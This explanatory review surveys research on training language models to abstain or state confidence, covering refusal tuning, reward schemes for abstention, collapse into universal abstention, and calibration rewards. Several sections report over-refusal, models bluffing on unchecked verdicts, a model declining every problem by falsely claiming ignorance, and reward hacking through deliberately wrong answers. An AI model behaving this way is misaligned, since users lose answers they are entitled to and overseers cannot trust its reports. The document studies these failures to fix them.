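Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, trace over-refusal to two faults in the labels. One is that similar questions can receive opposite labels. In their example, a model correctly says that O'Hare International Airport is in Chicago, but wrongly says the same of Chicago Rockford International Airport, which is in Rockford. The training data therefore keeps the model's answer to the first question and replaces its answer to the second with "I don't know". Because the model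 represents the two questions in nearly the same way, training on the second also pushes it towards declining the first. For each question a model got wrong, the researchers found the correctly answered question with the most similar internal representation. Pairs with nearly identical representations were common across several models and datasets.

The other fault is that labels become outdated. The developer tests the model before training and then keeps the labels fixed, but fine-tuning changes which questions the model can answer. For example, a model might at first answer that one Scottish league team has a name ending in "United", which is wrong, and later in training give the correct answer, three. The training target is still "I don't know", so the model learns to decline a question it can now answer. Zhu and colleagues checked how common this is by briefly training Llama 3 8B on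 MMLU questions it already answered well. Among the questions where it had given the right option a probability below 0.5, that probability rose for 69%. A rise does not always turn a wrong answer into a right one, so the share of outdated labels was probably lower.

Marking errors add to the noise. Cheng and colleagues counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer, a test that agrees with human markers about 90% of the time on TriviaQA. A correct answer worded differently from the reference can therefore cause a known question to be labelled unknown.

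### Attempts to repair the labels

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, CRaFT, removes doubtful questions before the main training. They sample ten answers to each trivia question and record the share that is correct and how much the answers agree. They then briefly train a copy of the model on the questions it answers most accurately and consistently, and test it again. If the success rate on an unknown question does not fall after this brief training, they drop the question because its "unknown" label may become wrong during the main training. From the remaining questions, they keep the known ones with the most consistent answers and the unknown ones with the least consistent answers, and fine-tune the original model on those.

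The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B on new questions from the two datasets used in training. "Plain tuning" sorts the questions by correctness alone.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Plain tuning | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% |
| MMLU | CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% |
| TriviaQA | Plain tuning | 45.4% | 13.2% | 41.4% |
| TriviaQA | CRaFT | 43.5% | 10.9% | 45.6% |

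CRaFT gave a lower share of right answers than plain tuning in seven of the paper's eight comparisons, although the paper presents it as a way to reduce over-refusal. Its gain was mostly in fewer wrong answers. On MMLU, CRaFT lost 10.6 points of right answers and removed 12 points of wrong ones. Withholding the plainly tuned model's answers at random would have removed only about 3.6 points of wrong answers for the same loss of right ones.

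CRaFT has the best overall score on every test in the paper. This score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong answers multiplied by a penalty, which is set so that the untuned model scores zero. For Llama 3 on MMLU, the penalty is about 2, and CRaFT scores 34.0 against 20.4 for plain tuning. With a penalty below about 0.9, plain tuning would score higher. Of the questions the model doesn't know, CRaFT keeps those with the least consistent answers, so it is least likely to train the model to decline questions to which it consistently gives the same wrong answer.

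An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, use a probe to clean the labels. They train the probe on one set of marked trivia questions and apply it to a second set. They keep only the quarter of the second set on which the probe is most confident, and use its predictions as the labels. The probe's AUROC was below 0.6 on the questions nearest its boundary, barely better than guessing, so leaving them out removes many unreliable labels.

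The improvement was small. An and colleagues score models out of 100 on both answering known questions and declining unknown ones. With their method, Qwen3-8B scored 77.6 on TriviaQA, compared with 75.0 with the abstaining form of R-Tuning. Keeping only the questions that the model got right ten times out of ten or not at all gave a score of 76.2, so repeated sampling provided nearly half of the gain without a probe. When they varied the proportion of known questions in the training data, right and wrong answers rose and fell together. They concluded that this kind of tuning cannot eliminate over-refusal and wrong answers at the same time.

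Over-refusal may also occur because training a model to recognize unknown questions can weaken its ability to follow other instructions. Li, Tang and Yang (2024), in *Know the Unknown*, studied this in a different task, where the model must answer from a supplied passage. A question counts as unknown if the passage lacks the answer, even if the model learned it elsewhere. The first of the two stages in their uncertainty-sensitive tuning trains the model only to judge whether a passage is sufficient. After this stage, Llama 2 7B declined 84% of unknown questions, up from 58%, but its accuracy on known questions fell from 79% to 52%.

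Ordinary fine-tuning on 300 answerable questions restored that accuracy to 77%, but the model then declined only 21% of the unknown questions. Li and colleagues argue that the model learned to ignore the instruction to decline because it never applied to those 300 examples. Their second stage uses the same number of answerable questions but adds instructions that do affect the reply, such as a required tense or length, and trains the model on answers that obey all the instructions. Accuracy on known questions returned to 80%, and the model declined 93% of the unknown ones. Results were less striking for two other models. One of them, Mistral 7B, declined 75% of the unknown questions after the second stage, about the same as after the first.

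This suggests that over-refusal is not always caused by faulty labels, and that a developer can accidentally undo refusal training with a small amount of later fine-tuning. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites other recent work in which fine-tuning weakened models' ability to abstain.

### What the tuned model has learned

A model might decline more of the questions it should after tuning for several reasons. It might have memorized the questions it failed. It might have learned which types of question it tends to get wrong, such as the birthplaces of minor politicians. Or it might have learned to say "I don't know" in response to internal signals like the ones probes detect. The difference matters when users ask about subjects the training data did not cover. Memorizing questions would not help there, and learning question types would help only if the new types resembled the old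 ones.

On new questions from familiar subjects, the tuned models decline many and become more accurate on the rest, so memory of the training questions can't be the whole explanation. Unfamiliar subjects are a harder test. On ParaRel questions from subject areas left out of training, the untuned 13-billion-parameter model was right on 69% of those that the model tuned with the abstaining variant of R-Tuning answered, and on about 20% of those it declined. On unfamiliar MMLU subjects the figures were 63% and about 34%, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. The tuned model had therefore learned something that applies to new subjects, though it may not be about its own knowledge. Zhang and colleagues also put the training questions to GPT-3.5, and its answers usually varied more on the questions that the smaller models had failed. Recognizing questions that are hard for models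 in general would therefore account for much of the sorting.

A model can score well on several popular tests without recognizing which answers it doesn't know. R-Tuning models declined 87% to 99% of questions without answers, such as why mice can catch cats or how long an invented animal lives, but they could have done so only because the questions look odd. Yang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by asking who wrote particular scientific papers from 2023, which Llama 2 could not have known. The version with separately labelled samples declined 86% of these questions but only 9% of the easy ones that the original model had answered correctly, so it was not merely declining everything. However, all the questions about 2023 papers ask who wrote them, so a model that had learned to decline that kind of question would do just as well.

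Training a model on labels from other models' mistakes comes closer to testing for self-knowledge. Cheng and colleagues did this with Llama 2 7B, using labels from Mistral and Baichuan 2. If fine-tuning taught only which questions are hard in general, these labels should work almost as well as Llama's own. The truthful rate fell from 75% with Llama's own labels to 69% with Mistral's and 62% with Baichuan's. But the borrowed sets also contained more refusals, and the models trained on them declined more questions, which could explain the drop without any self-knowledge. Matching the number of refusals in each set would have helped rule out this explanation.

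Most of the models that An and colleagues tuned declined more questions about invented entities than about real things, even when the questions about real things had no valid answer. This suggests that refusal depended partly on whether the model recognized a name.

More recent tests show that the ability can transfer poorly. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained small models to answer or decline questions about events in time, but they generalized poorly to other domains. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested two Trust-Align models, which their developers had fine-tuned for better abstention, on questions that came with retrieved documents. Both correctly declined about 90% of the unanswerable questions, up from 36% and 57% before tuning. But they attempted only about 43% of the answerable ones, and on those they were about as accurate as the original models had been on nearly all of them (52%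 against 50%, and 57% against 61%). Tuning had made the models better at recognizing when an answer was unavailable, but it had hardly helped them recognize when their own answer would be wrong, since declining the questions they were likely to get wrong should have raised their accuracy on the rest.

A cleaner test would keep the subject and form of the question fixed and vary only whether the model can answer. For example, a developer could collect birthplace questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong, and others with the reverse result, then tune each model to decline the ones it got wrong. Models that relied on question type or general difficulty would decline the same questions, while models that used signals about their own knowledge would decline different ones. Ashuach and colleagues tested probes on such questions and found that using a model's own activations helped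 only a little, and only for facts. A tuned model may therefore have little self-knowledge to draw on, and could still do well on most tests of unfamiliar subjects by judging how hard a question is for models in general.

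## Reinforcement learning that scores answers, errors and abstentions

Refusal tuning fixes the target replies before training begins, so its labels go out of date as the model changes. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the developer scores the model's current replies at every step. The developer sets how many points a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention earn, but does not decide which questions the model should decline. If training works as intended, the model learns to answer whenever its chance of being right is above the answer threshold implied by those points.

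### The training loop

Most of this work uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). A single step runs as follows.

1. Sample several replies, often eight, to a question with a known answer.
2. Compare each reply with the reference answer and mark it as right, wrong or an abstention.
3. Give each reply the reward for its mark.
4. Subtract the group's average reward from each reply's reward. Standard GRPO then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This gives the reply's advantage.
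5. Adjust the model so that replies with a positive advantage become more probable and replies with a negative one become less probable.

Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the trained and original models' probabilities for replies differ.

Because of step 4, a reward matters only in comparison with the other rewards in the group. Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers usually rewards right answers and gives all other responses the same lower score. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect on a group with one abstention and one wrong answer. If both receive −1, the average is −1 and both advantages are zero, so training favours neither. *TruthRL* instead gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.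 The group's average is then −0.5, so training makes the abstention more likely and the wrong answer less likely.

The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four sets of factual questions that the model answered without retrieved documents.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Refusal tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 63% |
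| Reward for right answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 63% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |

Refusal tuning and the three-way reward made the model decline about equally often, but only the three-way reward lowered the risk. It did so on each of the four sets, so the improvement did not come simply from declining the hardest set. The comparison is somewhat unfair to refusal tuning, because Wei and colleagues labelled a question as unknown only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong. This very lenient cut-off trained the model to answer many questions it would usually get wrong. Rewarding only right answers gave the highest accuracy and eliminated abstention. On these figures, the three-way reward is the better choice for any penalty *L* above about 0.13.

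Results were better still when the model could read retrieved documents. On CRAG, one of the four sets, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% while right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. Here reinforcement learning improved the model's answers as well as its decisions about when to answer.

A reward of −1 for errors corresponds to *L* = 1, for which Chow's rule gives a threshold of 0.5. The training loop leads to the same threshold. Suppose two of eight replies are abstentions, which score 0. If four of the others are right and two are wrong, the average reward is (4 − 2)/8 = +0.25. The abstentions scored below average, so they become less probable. If two are right and four are wrong, the average is −0.25 and the abstentions become more probable. With three of each, the average is zero and the abstentions are neither encouraged nor discouraged. This threshold is low for many uses, since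 a model that followed it perfectly would still answer a question that it gets wrong 40% of the time.

### Changing what an abstention earns

A developer can move the threshold by paying or charging for abstentions. If an abstention earns *a*, and right and wrong answers still earn +1 and −1, answering has the higher expected score when 2*p* − 1 > *a*, or

*p* > (1 + *a*)/2.

A reward of 0.3 for abstaining therefore raises the threshold to 0.65, and a penalty of 0.5 lowers it to 0.25. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) let the user specify a threshold *t*. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as giving abstentions a reward of 2*t* − 1, which by the formula above sets the threshold at *t*.

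Pan and colleagues' own method varies the reward for abstaining from question to question. In each group of replies, they calculate the success rate *s*, the share of non-abstaining replies that are right. An abstention avoids an expected loss of 1 − *s* but gives up an expected gain of *s*, so they set its reward at 1 − 2*s*. With one right answer, five wrong answers and two abstentions, *s* is 1/6 and each abstention gets 0.67. With five right answers and one wrong, each abstention gets −0.67.

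They add this bonus to the advantage, after step 4, instead of including it in the reward. On a hard question, a higher reward for abstaining would raise the group's average reward and weaken the reinforcement of the rare right answer. When they included the bonus in the reward, accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points.

The bonus leaves the threshold at a success rate *s* of 0.5. It is positive below 0.5 and negative above it, and the three-way reward already pushed abstentions in those directions. The method pushes harder the further *s* is from 0.5. This made little difference on AbstentionBench, a collection of tests that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. The main score is F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines with the share of its abstentions that are warranted. Pan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 656 questions, and their method had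 a higher F1 than the plain three-way reward on 17 of 31 test sets, with almost the same average accuracy (72.6% against 72.7%). They trained each version only once. A bonus at 0.3 of full strength did worse than no bonus. They attribute this to unstable training, but it could also be chance.

### Paying the model to say what is missing

Some questions can't be answered because they leave out information. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) give the example of a problem that defines *x* and then asks for *x*² + *y*. Saying only "I don't know" is correct but not very helpful, so they also reward the model for pointing out that *y* is undefined.

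They know in advance which training questions are answerable, and use a different reward for each kind:

| Reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | not possible |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", without the right explanation | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |

A small language model checks the explanation against a reference. The model earns a further point for putting its reply in the required format.

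On answerable questions, this scheme reverses TruthRL's ranking of errors and abstentions. A wrong answer scores 0 and an abstention scores −1, so the model should guess even when it has no chance of being right. Abstaining is better only if the question is likely to be unanswerable. Let *u* be the probability that it is, and suppose the model would certainly fail if it were answerable. Answering then scores 0. Abstaining with the right explanation scores *u* − (1 − *u*) on average, which is positive only when *u* is above 0.5. Without the right explanation, the average is 0.3*u* − (1 − *u*), which is positive only when *u* is above about 0.77. The reward therefore trains a model to recognize faulty questions rather than gaps in its own knowledge.

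Liang and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 4,600 worked examples of answering and abstaining, then applied reinforcement learning to a mixture in which about 30% of the questions were unanswerable. On their own test, the trained model declined 68.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%, and correctly explained what was wrong with 55.1% of them, up from 0.6%. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, did so for 46.5%. Accuracy on answerable questions also rose, from 48.8% to 57.2%.

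Over-refusal remained a problem. The model declined 20.4% of the answerable questions, slightly more than before, and 36.2% without the penalty for declining them. When Liang and colleagues left unanswerable questions out of training, it declined only 0.5% of the answerable ones and its accuracy rose about ten points to 67.5%, but it also declined hardly any of the unanswerable questions.

### When the model stops answering

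In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested how sensitive models are to the reward for abstaining. They trained two small models on four-option questions from medical entrance exams, with "I Don't Know" added as a fifth option. A right answer scored +1 and a wrong one −1. The table gives the share of questions each model declined after training, alongside the threshold implied by the formula above.

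| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 100% | 41% |

The test used only about 100 questions, but the difference between the models is large and follows their accuracy before training. Granite was right on 46.8% of the questions when it had to answer, and it began declining most questions once the threshold was above that figure. Qwen was right on 67.5%, which is higher than every threshold in the table, and it declined more questions only gradually. A model that judged each question separately should not change as abruptly as Granite did, because a model with an average accuracy of 47% can still be fairly sure of some answers.

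Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested the same point more directly. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B grade-school maths problems and told it to reply "I don't know" if it was not sure. The reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −*L* for a wrong answer. Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered. At that accuracy, answering everything scores 0.701 − 0.299*L* on average, so it is better than answering nothing only when *L* is below a critical penalty of 2.34.

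They trained the model for 100 steps at each of four penalties, with two runs each at the lowest and the highest. Before training, the model declined to answer 2% of the held-out problems.

| Penalty *L* | Multiple of the critical penalty | Answer threshold | Declined after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.88 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 6% |
| 9.38 | 4 | 0.90 | at least 99% in both runs |

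At the highest penalty, the model declined every problem that it had solved in all eight samples before training. Some of these may have had a true success rate below the 0.90 threshold, but it is unlikely that all of them did. At the two lower penalties, the model made the opposite mistake and still answered most problems on which its original success rate was below the threshold for that penalty. In both cases, the penalty mainly affected how willing the model was to answer in general, rather than which problems it answered.

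The run at 2.93 kept answering, although the penalty was above the critical value, because training had improved the model's maths. Within 40 steps, its accuracy on the training problems it answered had passed the 0.75 it needed. Declining hard problems does not fully explain this gain, since accuracy rose by a similar amount at the lowest penalty, where the model declined almost nothing. At the highest penalty, accuracy had reached 0.80 in one run and 0.77 in the other when the model stopped answering, still well short of the 0.90 it needed. Without answers to reward, it could not improve further.

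Bottman and Oblomkov mainly study bluffing, in which a model is rewarded for a verdict that nobody checks, such as declaring a program correct. In the maths experiment, the unchecked verdict is "I don't know". Comparison with a reference answer can identify a wrong answer, but not whether a model that abstained could have solved the problem. Adding *L* to all three rewards makes the parallel with bluffing clearer and doesn't affect training, because step 4 subtracts the average. A wrong answer then earns 0, an abstention always earns *L*, and a right answer earns 1 + *L*. The model that declined every problem received the guaranteed *L* each time, often by falsely claiming not to know the answer.

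Training can also fail because the model never tries abstaining. If no reply in a group is an abstention, step 5 has no abstention to reinforce. On harder, open-ended maths problems, Jha and colleagues' Granite model said "I don't know" to 0.03% of the questions before training and to none afterwards. When they fine-tuned the model beforehand on data in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know", it abstained on 39% of the problems after reinforcement learning. It answered 35% correctly and 26% incorrectly, compared with 66% and 34% for the model that never abstained. Losing 31 points of right answers to avoid 8 points of wrong ones is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 3.9.

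### Why the reward and the pull towards the original model vanish together

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for a collapse into abstention. It treats the decision to answer as a gate that opens with probability *a* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*v*)), where *v* is a number that training adjusts. The model nearly always answers when *v* is large and positive, and nearly always abstains when *v* is large and negative.

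If the model is right with probability *p* when it answers, its expected score on a question is *a* × *m*, where *m* = *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*. The gradient, meaning the rate at which the score changes as *v* changes, is

*a*(1 − *a*) × *m*.

The KL penalty should pull *v* back towards its original value, *v*₀. Its pull is proportional to

*a*(1 − *a*) × (*v* − *v*₀).

The reward for a good answer and the penalty that developers rely on to keep the model near its starting point both have their effect on training multiplied by *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the fraction of questions the model answers. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers one question in 10,000. As the model stops answering, both lose their effect on training.

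The KL penalty only weakly discourages a model from abstaining on every question, because it averages over the current model's replies. If the original model abstained 12% of the time, a model that always abstains has a divergence from it of only ln(1/0.12) = 2.12. Developers typically multiply this by a coefficient between 0.001 and 0.05, so the penalty for always abstaining is at most about 0.11 points per question.

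The shared factor explains why a model would stay collapsed, but not why it would collapse on questions it can answer. For those, *m* is positive and the reward pushes *v* up. Che and colleagues show that in their model the collapse needs three conditions:

- Answering every question would lose points on average.
- The decisions on different questions depend on shared parameters, and the signal that distinguishes one question from another has a limited range.
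- Abstention is something the model can choose during training.

One of their simulations shows how the conditions combine. The model has a 0.9 chance of being right on half of the questions and a 0.2 chance on the other half, and the penalty for a wrong answer is 4.5. Answering scores an average of 0.9 − 0.1 × 4.5 = +0.45 on an easy question and 0.2 − 0.8 × 4.5 = −3.4 on a hard one, so the best policy is to answer only the easy half. But both kinds of question affect a shared parameter that sets how likely the model is to answer in general, and the hard ones lower it much more than the easy ones raise it. The model therefore stops answering easy questions too, before it has learned to tell the two kinds apart. Even with a strong signal of which questions were easy, the trained model answered none, while the best policy would have answered 47% of the questions. If every question had its own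 parameter, training would settle close to Chow's rule.

Che and colleagues call the resulting pattern a collapse law. The average loss per question is roughly proportional to 1/*t*, where *t* is training time, so it halves each time *t* doubles. A developer who watches only the average reward sees it rise steadily towards zero, which looks like progress. They would see the problem at once if they also tracked the share of questions answered.

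### How group normalization changes the penalty

The division in step 4, known as group normalization, can change the developer's penalty. Suppose *L* is 4.5, which makes the threshold 4.5/5.5 = 0.82, and a group of eight contains seven abstentions and one answer.

If the answer is right, the rewards are one 1 and seven 0s. Their average is 0.125 and their standard deviation is 0.331, so the answer's advantage is (1 − 0.125)/0.331 = 2.65. If the answer is wrong, the average is −0.5625 and the standard deviation is 1.488, so its advantage is (−4.5 + 0.5625)/1.488 = −2.65. The larger penalty increases the answer's distance from the average and the standard deviation by the same factor, so it doesn't change the advantage. Right and wrong answers therefore have advantages of equal size, as though *L* were 1, and the threshold drops to 0.5.

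Without the division, the advantages would be 0.875 and −3.94, and the threshold would still be 0.82. With the division, training encourages the model to answer a question it has a 60% chance of getting right, even though the expected score for answering under the developer's rule is 0.6 − 0.4 × 4.5 = −1.2.

This happens only when answers are so rare that a group seldom contains more than one. When answers are more common, the penalty again discourages answering such questions. For questions with a success rate between 0.5 and 0.82, the two effects balance when the model answers roughly one time in *G*, where *G* is the group size. The abstention rate on these questions therefore depends on the group size, which developers normally choose for other reasons, and not on the penalty. Normalization does not cause the collapse, since Bottman and Oblomkov left the division out and their model still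 stopped answering.

### Tests on language models

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using short trivia questions. They restricted the first token of each reply to either answer or refuse, so they could read the probability of answering directly. They built a training mixture on which answering every question would lose points. Their method did not divide by the standard deviation.

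In all three runs of the smaller model, its median probability of answering collapsed from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps, measured on 500 held-out questions that it answered well. The model could still answer correctly, and was right 94% to 97% of the time when the researchers forced it to reply. By the end, the gradient from the reward was zero and the gradient from the KL penalty was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

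As a control, the researchers removed the rewards on hard questions, which the model usually got wrong, and kept everything else the same, including the KL penalty. The median probability of answering easy questions then stayed at 1.000 in all three runs. The penalties on hard questions had therefore made the model abstain on easy ones, as the theory predicts.

In its only training run, the 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten steps. It started again about 6,000 steps later. By the end, its median probability of answering was back at 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65, so it still declined many questions it could answer. The theory allows for such a late recovery, but few developers would continue a run for thousands of steps after the model had stopped answering.

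They tested normalization separately by training a four-parameter gate on top of a frozen model. When answers were rare, the size of the penalty made no difference, as predicted. This is weaker evidence than training a whole model would provide.

These models are small and come from a single family, and the conditions were chosen to produce a collapse. An ordinary model does not have to decide at the first token and can hedge or refuse halfway through a reply. But Bottman and Oblomkov let their model reason before giving its final answer or abstaining, and it also collapsed. They also cite Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), whose model temporarily abstained too much under one penalty and collapsed into universal abstention under a harsher one.

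TruthRL is a counterexample, since its models kept answering. Che and colleagues point out that its penalty is 1, so normalization changes nothing, and suggest that answering everything may not have lost points on its training questions. The second suggestion is plausible for the runs with retrieved documents but less so for those without. On CRAG without documents, Llama 3.1 8B gave more wrong answers than right ones before training (44.5% against 40.1%), but it still answered 55% of the questions afterward. These are test results, and the training questions may have been easier. Still, a negative average score probably does not make a collapse certain in an ordinary model, which may separate easy questions from hard ones faster than the simplified gate does.

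### Which remedies researchers have tested

A scoring rule that is right for a rational agent can still train a model to follow the wrong policy. Chow's rule gives the best policy for when to answer and when to abstain, but training makes a series of small adjustments, each affecting many questions at once, and these are not guaranteed to produce a model that follows the rule.

The simplest precaution is to measure the model's success rate before training and keep the penalty below the critical value. In the maths experiment this prevented the collapse, but the model declined at most 3% of the problems. A developer who wants a threshold of 0.9 from a model that is right 70% of the time needs another method.

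Training can start with a lenient reward that becomes stricter once the model has improved. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on a logic task where a model must say whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules. The model earned points for correctly saying that a conclusion follows, even without a valid proof, so it could gain by bluffing. After 160 steps under a strict reward from the start, it correctly identified only 20% to 47% of the conclusions that did not follow. When it trained first under a more generous reward for valid work, it identified 78% to 82% under the same strict reward. Each result comes from three runs. The equivalent for abstention would be to raise the penalty for errors gradually, which Bottman and Oblomkov did not try.

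Another common technique is to discard groups in which every reply earned the same reward, such as eight abstentions, and to sample new ones until the rewards differ. Che and colleagues prove that this cannot prevent the collapse. Each step becomes more effective but needs proportionally more samples, so the expected push from the reward is the same per sample. They also calculate that reversing the KL divergence would keep the model answering at some minimum rate, but they did not test this on a language model.

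The tested fix removes abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, a scoring rule rewards accurate confidence reports, and the developer applies the threshold only after training. On the same mixture of questions that had led the 1.5-billion-parameter model to abstain, coverage rose from 47% to about 80%.

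## Training a model to say how sure it is

When a reward scores correct answers, errors and abstentions, the penalty for an error is fixed before training, so the model can learn at most whether each question falls above or below one threshold. Training the model to state a probability keeps more information. The model answers every question and adds its probability of being correct, such as 0.7. A checker compares the answer with the reference, and the reward depends on both the stated probability and whether the answer was correct. A user with a penalty of 1 for errors and a user with a penalty of 9 can then apply different thresholds to the same stated probabilities.

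### Why squared error favours the true probability

Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability *q* and this outcome, so lower is better. If the true probability of being right is *p*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

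The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when *q* = *p*, so the model does best by stating the true probability.

If an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, a report of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and a report of 0.95 has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.9025 = 0.2725. The difference, 0.0625, is the square of the 0.25 by which the second report is too high.

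A scoring rule is called proper if a model minimizes its average penalty by reporting its actual chance of being correct. Squaring the difference between the report and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not) gives a proper rule, but using the absolute difference does not. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the absolute difference gives an average penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1, so the model would learn to claim certainty.

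### Why right answers must earn something too

When a model honestly reports its probability *p* of being right, its expected Brier penalty is still *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero if the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model trained on the Brier score alone can therefore get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrongly and stating a confidence of 0. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way that had answered 63% of HotpotQA questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to zero because it learned to give empty or trivial answers and report no confidence in them.

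Their own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds a point for a right answer:

reward = correct − (*q* − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0. With a report of 0.7, a right answer earns 0.91 and a wrong one −0.49. A model that reports honestly earns *p*² on average, so it always gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Some proper scoring rules break this arrangement. The logarithmic score gives a penalty of −ln *q* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, with no upper limit. Even with the extra point for being right, honestly reported confidence gives a negative expected score unless *p* is above about 0.65, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores zero. In a toy task of predicting the next draw from five options, the model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer almost every time, while the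 one trained with the Brier score was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version reached 59.5% accuracy, so the flaw does not always show up in practice.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions for the main experiment. For many of these questions, they removed some of the paragraphs needed to answer, so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. The table compares RLCR with an ordinary reward for right answers, used either alone or with a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier trained to judge the answers. The researchers calculated calibration error by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence, finding the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size.

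| Test | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | With classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other datasets | Right answers only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other datasets | With classifier | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Six other datasets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

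The new reward removed most of the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the gain came from the reward rather than from having the model analyse its uncertainty. Asking the ordinarily trained model to do that analysis first lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 without it.

RLCR's advantage over an outside classifier is less certain. After training on mathematics, both had a calibration error of 0.10, but the classifier had an AUROC of 0.78 and RLCR 0.67. RLCR's calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is also still large. When the researchers sampled several answers to the same question from these datasets, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 1.

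### Abstaining only after training

Che and colleagues used the same kind of reward in the fix they tested for the collapse into abstention. In that fix, the model always answers and the developer applies the threshold afterwards.

Training a model to report its confidence avoids the collapse because the training signal no longer contains the factor that shrinks as the model abstains more. Under the Brier score, the push on the reported confidence is 2(*p* − *q*), where *p* is the model's chance of being right and *q* is the confidence it reports. If the model reports 0.05 on a question it has a 0.9 chance of getting right, the push is 1.7, close to the maximum of 2. The push gets stronger the further the report is from the truth, and because the model answers every question, the checker always has an answer to mark.

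Che and colleagues also argue that a right answer should earn more than one point. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, a model that is right with probability *p* and reports that probability has an expected reward of *p*². This is nearly flat close to *p* = 0, so a small improvement on a question the model always gets wrong adds almost nothing to the reward. With two points for a right answer, the expected reward is *p*² + *p*, which rises by at least as much as *p* does.

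In the simulation where the penalty rule had stopped the model from answering, the confidence-reporting version answered 44% of the questions, against 47% for the best possible policy, and earned 97% of the best possible score. Che and colleagues then trained language models with a threshold of 0.82. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage was low at first because its reported confidence was often below the threshold, even on questions it got right more than 90% of the time. As coverage rose, accuracy rose from 43% to 69% and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model ended with a coverage of 98% and a Brier score of 0.05.

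However, a small linear layer computed these models' confidence from their activations before they answered, much as a probe would. The argument about the training signal applies to confidence computed this way, and Che and colleagues did not test confidence that the model writes as text.

### When a model keeps writing the same numbers

Training a model to write its confidence as a number may be difficult. The number is a choice of tokens, and reinforcement learning can only adjust choices that the model actually tries. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, prove that the strength of the training signal on each possible value is at most proportional to the probability that the model states it. If a model states 0.95 in 99% of its replies, training has little effect on the other values. A similar factor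 stalls training when a model has stopped answering.

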